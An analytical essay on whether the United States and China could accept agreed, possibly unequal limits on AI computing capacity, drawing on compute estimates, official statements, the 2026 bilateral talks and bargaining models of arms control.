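# Whether rival powers would accept unequal limits on AI compute

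## Compute quotas and where the United States and China start

A compute quota is a limit, agreed between states, on the computing capacity that each may hold or use for artificial intelligence. The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing capacity and build nearly all of the leading models, so an effective limit would have to bind both. Most recent estimates put US capacity at between seven and twelve times China's. An agreement would have to codify that gap, narrow it or eliminate it, and it is far from obvious that both governments could accept any of these options.

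The usual reason for wanting limits is the AI race. The US developer Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026) that a close race would push firms to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate. Its remedy is a larger American lead, one sign that the idea of an agreed limit is contested.

Compute here means the capacity of specialised AI chips. An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts those numbers using data, and answering a user requires further calculations with them. Chips such as the H100, which the US company Nvidia began shipping in 2022, do many of these calculations at once. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of such chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that compiles much of the public data on AI compute.

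Chips differ in computing power, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

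A quota on compute is at least conceivable because chips are physical objects that few firms can make. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) describes how Epoch AI uses this to track the chips through customs records. Once installed, the chips need buildings, power and cooling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, partly from satellite images and a model of its cooling equipment.

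Algorithms can't be counted this way, because they can spread without anything crossing a border or drawing power from a grid. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that devised a way to reduce the computing and memory a model needs. Other Chinese labs, such as Z.ai, then adopted the method.

### What a quota could limit

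A compute quota would most naturally limit the stock of chips a state holds. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) measures national compute this way, as a country's stock of AI processors weighted by the effectiveness of each. But a quota would also need a rule for which chips count as a state's own. American cloud companies build data centres abroad, Chinese companies rent capacity abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they train their models on. Counting chips by owner, by location and by user would therefore give three different totals for each country.

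A limit on production would be easier to monitor, but it would not cover chips already installed, which last for several years. Negotiators would also have to decide which country each chip's production counts toward. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean firms.

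The number of operations actually used comes closest to what people worry about, because a chip that ranks advertisements isn't training a frontier model, and Google and Meta use a significant amount of AI compute for that sort of work. Use is also the hardest of the three to observe from outside. A customs record can show that a chip arrived, but not how it was used afterwards.

### Freeze, narrower ratio, parity

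The compute ratio is one state's quota, or its actual holdings, divided by the other's. Suppose the United States holds 100 units and China 10, which is roughly the real proportion. A frozen ratio would keep the proportion that exists when the agreement is signed. An agreed ratio could narrow the gap without closing it. Parity would give both states the same quota.

| Offer | United States | China | Ratio | Immediate effect |
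|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 10 | 10 to 1 | Neither side cuts or grows |
| Equal halving | 50 | 5 | 10 to 1 | Each side gives up half |
| 5 to 3, United States at 100 | 100 | 60 | 1.7 to 1 | China may grow sixfold |
| Common cap of 40 | 40 | 40 | 1 to 1 | United States cuts 60%, China may quadruple |

The halving and the common cap are both formally equal because each applies one identically worded rule to the two states. Yet the halving preserves the tenfold American lead exactly, while the cap eliminates it. Appealing to equal treatment therefore settles very little until the parties specify what should be equal.

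The ratio also does not determine how much compute each side may have. Parity at 40 would require the United States to give up most of its compute. Parity at 100 would let it keep all its chips but end its lead, because China could grow tenfold. The 5 to 3 offer would also let the United States keep all its chips, but would only shrink its lead. An American government that cared about keeping its hardware would therefore rank these offers quite differently from one that cared about staying ahead.

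An agreement could also fix the ratio between the two countries' computing power while letting the totals grow. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the United States went from 100 units to 200 and China from 10 to 20, both would still comply with such an agreement, but the gap between them would double from 90 units to 180.

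### What each side holds and makes

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the newest national shares, dated 27 October 2026. Of all the AI compute acquired since 2022, 72% ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The American share is rising and reportedly reached 78% of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, also put the American advantage at roughly seven times in November.

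Other estimates are higher. In April 2026, Phillips-Robins and Tan put the ratio between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. A study that Anthropic cited in May projected about 11 to 1 if Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to American compute. These estimates are older, and the American share has grown since, so they must be higher because of differences in method, not because China has been catching up.

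An even older estimate that is still cited gives the United States a lead of only 5 to 1. Epoch AI put China's share of the world's performance in clusters of GPUs (the most common type of AI chip) at 15% in May 2025, and the US share at about three-quarters. Federal Reserve staff (2026) made a similar comparison using Epoch AI's data and treated even the Chinese figures as a lower bound, because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque.

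Current output is much more unequal than the stock. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful on average. In H100-equivalents, Huawei would produce 880,000 to Nvidia's 23 million, which is less than 4% as much, and only 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

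Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, gave a lower figure. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the 2026 Beijing summit, he put China's output for the year at about 2% of the computing power of US firms. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated 1% to 2% for Huawei alone. Its estimates, which Feith cites in a Hudson Institute publication, put Huawei's output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States.

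Much of the difference between 4% and 2% comes from the denominator, because Nvidia is only part of the American industry. Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice what Huawei will make all year. The numerator needs correcting too, because it leaves out other Chinese firms. Chan notes that Huawei made only about half of the domestic AI chips sold in China in 2025, and that its competitor Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 in 2026. Doubling Huawei's total as a crude allowance for these other firms still puts China's total under 8% of Nvidia's, and at an even smaller share of the total for all US firms. McGuire and Anthropic both want tighter export controls and have an interest in showing that China depends on foreign chips, but Epoch AI's chip-by-chip model gives similar figures.

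China makes little of the world's compute but holds a tenth of it because it has bought, stockpiled and smuggled foreign chips. How many more it can buy depends partly on the United States. A US rule of January 2026 allows case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind the current line. The Institute for Progress, in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips; Phillips-Robins and Tan estimated as many as 2 million. Three million chips would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

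### Why the estimates differ

The first difficulty is smuggling. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all Chinese compute and 3% of the world's, which implies totals of about 2 million H100-equivalents for China and 22 million for the world. If the number of legal and domestically made chips is held constant, the smuggling range puts China's total between about 1.6 million and 2.9 million. If the United States held three-quarters of the world's stock at that date, as Epoch AI had estimated, the ratio of American to Chinese compute would be between about 10 to 1 and a little under 6 to 1. That is a wide range for a quantity that a treaty would have to state as a number. The uncertainty would especially affect a treaty that froze the existing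 ratio, because its terms would depend on each country's actual holdings.

A quota based only on ownership would also miss rented capacity, because chips that a Chinese company rents from an American cloud provider would count as the provider's. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts lower and upper bounds of 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents on the amount that Chinese companies could be using in this way. Even the lower bound equals a third of China's own estimated stock.

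China's AI chips are also less powerful on average. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the computing power. Huawei's most powerful current chip has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100 in 8-bit operations. A quota that counted chips would therefore be worth far less to China than the same quota would be to the United States.

H100-equivalents remove most of that distortion but not all of it, because they measure only peak arithmetic on paper. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than this measure suggests, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. But some AI work depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory, and there Huawei's newest chip may match Nvidia's B300 per dollar. Measuring in electrical power gives a slightly different result again. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* derives a Chinese share of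 about 11% in gigawatts from Epoch AI's ownership data, which leave out smuggled chips. Negotiators would have to agree on the unit before the ratio, and each side would have reason to prefer the unit that makes its own chips look weak.

Even simple estimates of chip production can differ widely. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number at about 800,000.

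On the same figures, China's actual compute could remain far below its legal quota for some time. If China holds about 2 million H100-equivalents, quadrupling its holdings, as the common cap of 40 would allow, would require 6 million more. Huawei would need almost seven years to supply them at its 2026 rate, though rising output, other Chinese makers and imports would all shorten the wait.

### A much smaller gap between models

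The gap between the two countries' best AI models is much smaller than any of these ratios would imply. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity. McGuire put the overall Chinese lag at eight months and Wang at six to nine. None of these comparisons covers unreleased models.

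The growth rate of compute allows a rough conversion from a compute ratio to a time lag. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute has as much as the rival had about two and a half years earlier. With a seventh, it is a little over two years behind. The gap between American and Chinese models is smaller, at three to nine months.

No government has proposed a ratio between national compute totals. The closest proposals are targets for US export policy, which would require nothing of Beijing and put no limit on American compute. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wants Washington to approve chip exports only while US data-centre compute exceeds China's by at least 10 to 1. Phillips-Robins and Tan would aim for 8 or 9 to 1. Because there is no negotiating record, the evidence on whether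 either government could accept a ratio has to come from bargaining theory, earlier treaties between unequal rivals, and the declared positions of Washington and Beijing.

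## What each government has said it will not give up

The United States and China have both published aims for AI that, taken literally, would rule out some compute ratios, though neither has named a ratio it would refuse. American presidents of both parties have written that the United States must stay ahead. Chinese leaders have said since 2023 that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, which is hard to reconcile with a treaty that gives China the smaller quota.

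### The American texts

President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI in October 2024. Its first objective was that the United States "must lead the world's development of safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". The memorandum listed computing power and technical talent among the drivers of AI progress that the government should strengthen, and warned that a slow government would lose ground to competitors. A lead rules out parity, but it doesn't have to be large. With 100 units of compute, the United States would be ahead whether China had 60 or 90.

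Trump used a stronger word, "dominance", in an executive order he signed in January 2025, three days after taking office. The order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Sustaining dominance rules out at least a much narrower compute ratio. Enhancing it also rules out a freeze, because the American share of the world's compute is rising and a frozen ratio would stop the rise. Trump used nearly the same phrase in December 2025, in an order aimed at state AI laws.

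The AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens with a statement by Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan later gives a more practical reason, which is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and collect most of the economic and military benefits. It also describes advanced compute as a resource to deny to adversaries and recommends tighter export enforcement. Having the largest ecosystem is much easier than being unchallenged. A compute ratio of 5 to 3 would be enough for the United States to have the largest ecosystem, but a rival with 60% of American compute would still be a challenger by any normal use of the word.

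The White House's December 2025 National Security Strategy is more mixed. It says that the United States "rejects the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself", but also that American AI technology and standards should drive the world forward and that the country should preserve its advantage in military technologies, including AI. These aims don't strictly contradict one another, since a state can lead in a technology without dominating other states. An American negotiator who wanted to justify accepting a smaller lead would still find more support in the Strategy than in the Action Plan.

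US officials returned to harder language in 2026. In January Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth ordered his department to speed up America's "military AI dominance". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has done much of the public talking about AI diplomacy with China, said in May that keeping the US lead was "of utmost importance", as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. By November he was calling that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

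All of these texts are about leading in AI, and none specifically requires a lead in chips. In principle, the United States could accept equal compute and stay ahead with better algorithms. But China's best models are only months behind with roughly a tenth of the compute, so American officials would probably expect the United States to lose its lead in models too if compute were equal.

### The Chinese texts

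Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, one day after Washington tightened its controls on AI chips. The initiative calls for all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, to have "equal rights to develop and use AI", and for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" in AI governance. It opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

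An equal right to develop something is compatible with having very unequal amounts of it, just as two people can have the same right to buy land while one owns ten times as much. China's present position doesn't violate the principle as long as nobody stops China from building or buying more. The phrase is best read as a right to catch up, not a demand for parity. "Equal rules" means only formal equality. The passage on monopolies and coercion is mostly about export controls, and Washington could satisfy it by lifting them, even if China then stayed behind for decades.

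The rights in the initiative also belong to every country. If the United States and China each took a quota of 40 units and agreed to keep every other country far below that, they would have parity with each other, but Brazil or Indonesia could fairly call the arrangement a technological monopoly.

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries. It passed by consensus. The resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. Read strictly, that would be hard to reconcile with chip controls aimed at China, yet the United States supported the resolution and kept its controls. It could do both easily because the resolution is not binding and does not cover military uses.

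Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025 and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based there. Li warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The plan calls for more data centres and computing power around the world, which is close to the opposite of a quota, but it also calls for common standards for computing power, which a quota would need. China described the proposed organisation as a way to cooperate and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and nothing in the proposal would let the organisation cap a member's compute.

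China has taken the same position in its 2026 diplomacy. At the Shanghai conference in July, it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times. After the September summit in Washington, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for a central UN role in a "fairer and more equitable" system of AI governance, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

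Chinese leaders describe more ambitious aims to their own officials. The State Council's 2017 plan for AI set the goal of reaching world-leading levels by 2030, which goes beyond parity, and in April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that China should become self-reliant in AI hardware and software. These aims make it unlikely that Beijing wants only an end to export controls. Bessent's complaint about chip orders supports this view. AsiaOne quotes him describing a "paucity of orders" for the H200 chips that China may buy under licence, which he attributed to China building its own supply.

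The table compares the main phrases with the four offers from the previous section: a freeze at 10 to 1, an equal halving, a 5 to 3 ratio and a common cap.

| Phrase | Literal demand | Offers it would exclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Lead the world's development" (US, 2024) | Stay ahead by any margin | Common cap |
| "Sustain and enhance" dominance (US, 2025) | Stay far ahead and pull away | All four |
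| "Largest AI ecosystem" (US, 2025) | Be bigger by any margin | Common cap |
| "Equal rights to develop and use AI" (China, 2023) | A right to catch up | Freeze, halving, and 5 to 3 if permanent |
| "Equal rules" (China, 2023) | One rule for both states | 5 to 3 |
| No "technological monopolies" or coercion (China, 2023) | Freedom from export controls | None, if the controls end |

Only the common cap passes every Chinese test, and it fails every American one. Perversely, the "equal rules" test would allow the halving, which leaves China with 5 units, but exclude the 5 to 3 ratio, which would let China have 60.

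### The talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions on China's AI industry. No second round followed before Biden left office. The one notable result of that period was Biden and Xi's affirmation in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

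Talks on AI resumed around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. The two delegations discussed guardrails and a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder reported that Bessent thought these discussions would not be happening if China were ahead. The summit also produced a shared slogan, a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promised would be based on fairness and reciprocity. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that they meant different things by the slogan, with Washington promoting deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) were more hopeful and thought the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic kind of strategic dialogue.

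The next session took place within the trade negotiations, which also cover tariffs and investment. China's Commerce Ministry said the two sides held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism during the September round in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days and gave the dialogue formal status. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of what they had agreed, which differ only in small ways. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The State Council called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026" and the channel would be for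 "AI incidents".

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", a term researchers normally reserve for systems far more capable than people. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, as Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. But *Urgent* (2026), the report of the agreement by the state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The name matters little while the two sides are only exchanging views, but it could matter a great deal in a treaty, because a limit on compute for superintelligence in the researchers' sense might cover a small fraction of the chips that a limit on compute for AI would.

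The incident channel is still mostly an intention. Neither government has said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would qualify or what should follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) nonetheless reported that the summit had no major breakthroughs.

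In a speech on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the November round. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He had earlier named two subjects for later sessions: autonomous AI agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. China's public summary included none of these details. A week after the speech, the governments still hadn't announced a date for the round, according to EconoTimes. Press accounts of the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November describe a conversation between Trump and Xi but mention no separate session of the dialogue.

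Trump said after that meeting that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" for AI, though they had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

The more specific result concerns weapons. The public account comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first commitment would cover a drone choosing a target, while the second might cover only the decision to start an operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the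 understanding would work. Either commitment goes well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

Neither government has published anything about these meetings that mentions a quota or ratio for compute, or a cap on data centres. Both publish very little, so such limits may have been discussed in private, but the agenda Bessent described has no item under which they would naturally arise. Compute has entered the talks mainly through China's objections to export controls, which are limits that one side imposes on the other. Washington has responded with more controls, announcing further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

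The two governments have agreed on a hotline, an exchange of testing methods and a promise to keep humans in command, all of which leave the balance of capabilities roughly unchanged. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition". A compute limit would be almost entirely about competition, so progress in the talks so far is weak evidence that either side would accept one.

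### Fixed positions or opening bids

Governments often declare something non-negotiable and then negotiate it, and some American behaviour suggests that they would do the same with "dominance". Biden, who wrote only of leading, barred the sale of H200 chips to China, while Trump, who wrote of unchallenged dominance, allowed it case by case. If they had meant these phrases literally, we would expect the opposite policies. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese firms that depend on American chips help to keep the American ecosystem the largest. The sales therefore don't prove that Washington would give up its lead, but they do show that officials can defend quite different chip policies, and quite different margins over China, as "dominance".

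The American goal of having at least some lead looks much firmer. It has survived a change of governing party, and Trump has used it to resist measures far milder than a quota. The Straits Times reported that in September he agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Two months later he endorsed "minimum guardrails" without defining them. Preserving leadership would be a much stronger reason to refuse parity in compute than to hesitate over guardrails.

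Bessent's remark in May that China was talking because the United States was ahead can support either reading. A lead that gets the other side to negotiate is something a government can trade. But Bessent wanted to use this lead to write American practices and values into the rules for AI and then "roll those out to the world". A government with that plan would expect to lose its influence over the rules if it lost its lead, so it would want a great deal in return for accepting parity.

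CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* interprets Xi's language of strategic stability in May as an attempt to gain time and head off new tariffs and export controls. The talk of equal rights could serve the same purpose, in which case it would be an opening bid and China's real demand would be access to chips. However, Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American curbs will only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Officials who believe this have less reason to make concessions to get the controls removed, least of all a permanently smaller quota. But they may not believe it, since anyone trying to persuade Washington that the controls are useless would say the same thing.

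Much of the language is also meant for audiences outside the negotiations. Trump could tell Americans that China had adopted his name for AI, while Chinese readers saw no sign of it. China's appeals to equal rights help it seek partners in the Global South, whether or not they describe what it would accept from Washington. Liu calls the result of the Beijing summit "a mutually useful ambiguity". An unequal quota, such as 100 for one country and 60 for the other, would be harder to present differently to each audience, because both would see the same numbers. An equally worded rule with unequal effects would leave some room to do so. If both countries halved their compute, American officials could say that they had kept a tenfold lead, and Chinese officials could say that the same rule bound both countries.

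Washington appears quite attached to staying ahead but fairly flexible about the size of its lead. In these texts, Beijing has never asked for equal compute now, and it has entered talks while far behind, but its principles leave almost no room for a treaty that would keep it behind permanently. The offer that conflicts least with both governments' positions would therefore be a temporary American lead, such as a 5 to 3 ratio for five years with nothing agreed after that. It would still conflict with China's demand for equal rules and Trump's promise to enhance American dominance.

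## When an unequal limit beats having no limit

A government that demands equality may still sign an unequal treaty if it expects to do worse without one. A state's no-agreement value is what it expects to get if there is no deal and the race goes on. A treaty that allowed China 60 units of compute and the United States 100 would fall short of China's stated principles, but China could still prefer it to an unrestrained race against a country with far more compute. The United States could accept the same treaty, and lose most of its lead, if it thought the race was dangerous enough.

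This way of thinking about arms limits dates from the early Cold War. The economist Thomas Schelling and his colleague Morton Halperin gave the classic statement of it in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) quotes their view that a country's military relation with potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides want to avoid a war that neither chose, to reduce the costs and risks of competing in arms, and to limit the violence if war comes. As Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) recounts, they thought arms control could involve more of some weapons as well as fewer, so they didn't equate it with disarmament.

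Robert Jervis writes in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that the fundamental postulate of arms control is that hostile states almost always share important military interests. But two states can both want a limit and still disagree about which one. Freezing a 10-to-1 American lead in compute might make the AI race as safe as a common cap would, but Washington would want the freeze and Beijing the cap.

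### Deals that both sides prefer to a fight

The political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight costly wars when some settlement would have left both better off. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two people who can divide $100 if they agree on a split. If they don't agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each on average ($50 minus the $20 cost). Both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30, even if one gets $31 and the other gets $69. The bargaining range is the set of deals that both prefer to no agreement.

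The deals each side will accept depend on what it expects to get from fighting, not on fairness. Suppose one side has an 80% chance of winning. The fight is now worth $60 to the stronger side and nothing to the weaker one, so the stronger side will refuse anything under $60. An even split was the obvious bargain when the odds were even, but it is now outside the range both sides would accept.

Fearon's result assumes, among other things, that leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the thing in dispute is divisible. Compute meets the second condition better than many things states have fought over, because a quota can be set at 60 units or 61. By contrast, two princes couldn't share the Spanish throne, one of Fearon's cases.

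In an AI race, unlike a war, the loser might keep most of what it had, and the winner might lose control of its own systems and suffer along with everyone else. A model of the bargain therefore needs to include a danger that both countries share.

### Adding the risk of catastrophe

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes that danger in a model of two rival countries that might agree to pause the development of frontier AI. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, describes each country's stakes with these quantities:

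- Y is the value of surviving, apart from any control over the other country or the technology.
- Z is the additional value of having strategic control.
- χ (chi) is the share of that control that the country would win in a race.
- p₀ is the probability of catastrophe if both countries pause, and p₂ is the probability if both race.
- d is the cost of pausing, and c is the cost of continuing development.

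A catastrophe, meaning a catastrophic AI failure or a loss of control over AI, wipes out both Y and Z. A pause is worth (1 − p₀)(Y + χZ) − d to a country, and a race is worth (1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − c. In Gan's main example, Y is 1, Z is 4 and each country would win half the control (χ = 0.5). A pause has a 10% risk of catastrophe (p₀) and development costs of 0.2 (d), while a race has a 40% risk (p₂) and costs of 0.8 (c). The pause is therefore worth 2.5 to each country and the race 1.0. Of the 1.5 difference, 0.9 comes from lower risk and 0.6 from lower development costs.

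A paused country in Gan's model keeps the same share of control that it would have won by racing, so every agreement in the paper is in effect a frozen ratio. The condition below is an adaptation of the model and not one of Gan's results. It replaces χ in the value of the agreement with a treaty share, s, which negotiators could set higher or lower than the race share. A country accepts the treaty if it is worth at least as much as the race, which means

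s ≥ [(1 − p₂)(Y + χZ) − (1 − p₀)Y − (c − d)] / [(1 − p₀)Z]

The numerator is the value of the race before costs, minus what the treaty would provide even to a country with no control at all, which is a better chance of survival and the saved costs. Control has to provide the remainder. The denominator is the value of having all the control under the treaty.

A quota fixes only a share of compute, but for simplicity suppose that this equals s, the share of control. A 5 to 3 ratio then gives the United States a share of 0.625. Suppose also that both governments expect a race to leave the United States with 0.8 of the control and China with 0.2. These figures assume that China catches up somewhat, since the United States now has about 0.88 of the two countries' compute, based on a 7 to 1 ratio.

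If the race is as risky as in Gan's example, it is worth 0.6 × 4.2 = 2.52 to the United States before costs. Subtracting 0.9 for survival under the treaty and 0.6 for saved costs leaves 1.02, and dividing by 3.6 gives a minimum share of about 0.28, so the United States would readily accept parity. China's minimum is below zero, so it would accept a treaty that gave it no control. Real governments would be far less accommodating because they also care about rank, pride and what a stronger rival might do later, which the formula leaves out.

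The result changes if the race adds little danger. Suppose the risk is 12% with a race and 10% with a treaty, and the saving in costs is 0.1. The United States now needs a share of about 0.75 and China about 0.16, so any treaty would have to give the United States between 0.75 and 0.84, or a ratio between roughly 3 to 1 and 5 to 1. Both countries would accept a freeze at the expected 4 to 1, but the United States would reject both 5 to 3 and parity.

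This pattern changes little if the race share is set to match today's compute ratio of 10 to 1. At the lower risk, acceptable ratios then fall between about 6 to 1 and 17 to 1, so a freeze still works and 5 to 3 still fails. At the higher risk, the minimum acceptable American share is only 0.36, and parity remains possible.

An American lead shifts the range of deals both governments would accept in the United States' favor, but doesn't narrow it. As long as both governments expect the same outcome from the race, the width of the range depends only on how much they would jointly gain by avoiding the race, relative to the value of control. A weak rival can therefore have many acceptable deals with a strong one, though most or all may be unequal.

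The formula also shows how risky a government would have to consider racing before it accepted each limit. With the saving held at 0.1 and the treaty risk at 10%, an American government that expected to win 0.8 of the control would accept 5 to 3 if it put the risk of racing at about 23%, and parity at about 33%. It would accept neither if it thought racing only slightly riskier than a treaty.

### When both governments expect to win

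The argument so far depends on both governments agreeing about who would win. In Fearon's $100 example, if each side is certain of winning, each values the fight at $80 and refuses to take less, but $100 cannot be divided to give both sides $80.

The United States and China could easily disagree in this way. An American official who looked at chips would see a lead of about ten to one and might expect 0.9 of the control. A Chinese official who looked at models would see a lag of only months and might expect 0.5. Both would have real evidence, but the shares they expect add up to 1.4.

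| Danger of the race | Expected race shares, US and China | US minimum | China's minimum | US shares that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.28 | Below zero | 0.28 to 1 |
| Low | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| High | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.35 to 0.92 |
| Low | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.46 | None |

In the low-risk case, the two minimums add up to 1.3, so no ratio satisfies both governments. No ratio works once their expected shares add up to more than about 1.09. In the high-risk case, disagreement hardly matters, because each government would accept 0.42 even if it were certain of winning all the control.

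Whether a deal exists therefore depends less on the size of the American lead than on how dangerous the two sides believe the race is and who they believe is winning. With enough fear of the race, they can reach a deal even if they seriously disagree about who is winning. Agreement about the winner only partly makes up for a lack of fear, because the only ratios both sides would then accept are close to the one the race would produce anyway.

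Governments could in principle compare evidence until their estimates of their own chances of winning added up to 1. Fearon argues that they often don't because each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces.

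AI has similar problems. Outside estimates of Huawei's output differ widely, and neither country's developers disclose everything about their unreleased models. China could correct a low American estimate by revealing undeclared compute, but doing so would risk tighter export controls. Because China could also overstate its chip supply to get better terms, Washington would discount its statements.

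Disclosure might not be enough even if both sides were honest. Fearon notes that military analysts can draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated. Nobody has seen an AI race end, so two competent governments with identical data could disagree about whether chips, algorithms or the speed of adoption will decide the outcome.

### Holding out for better terms

Two governments can agree that many compute ratios would be better than racing and still fail to settle on one. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats this as a separate problem from cheating. In the model there are two possible deals, and each state prefers a different one. Both are worse off for every year without agreement, but each waits in the hope that the other will give in.

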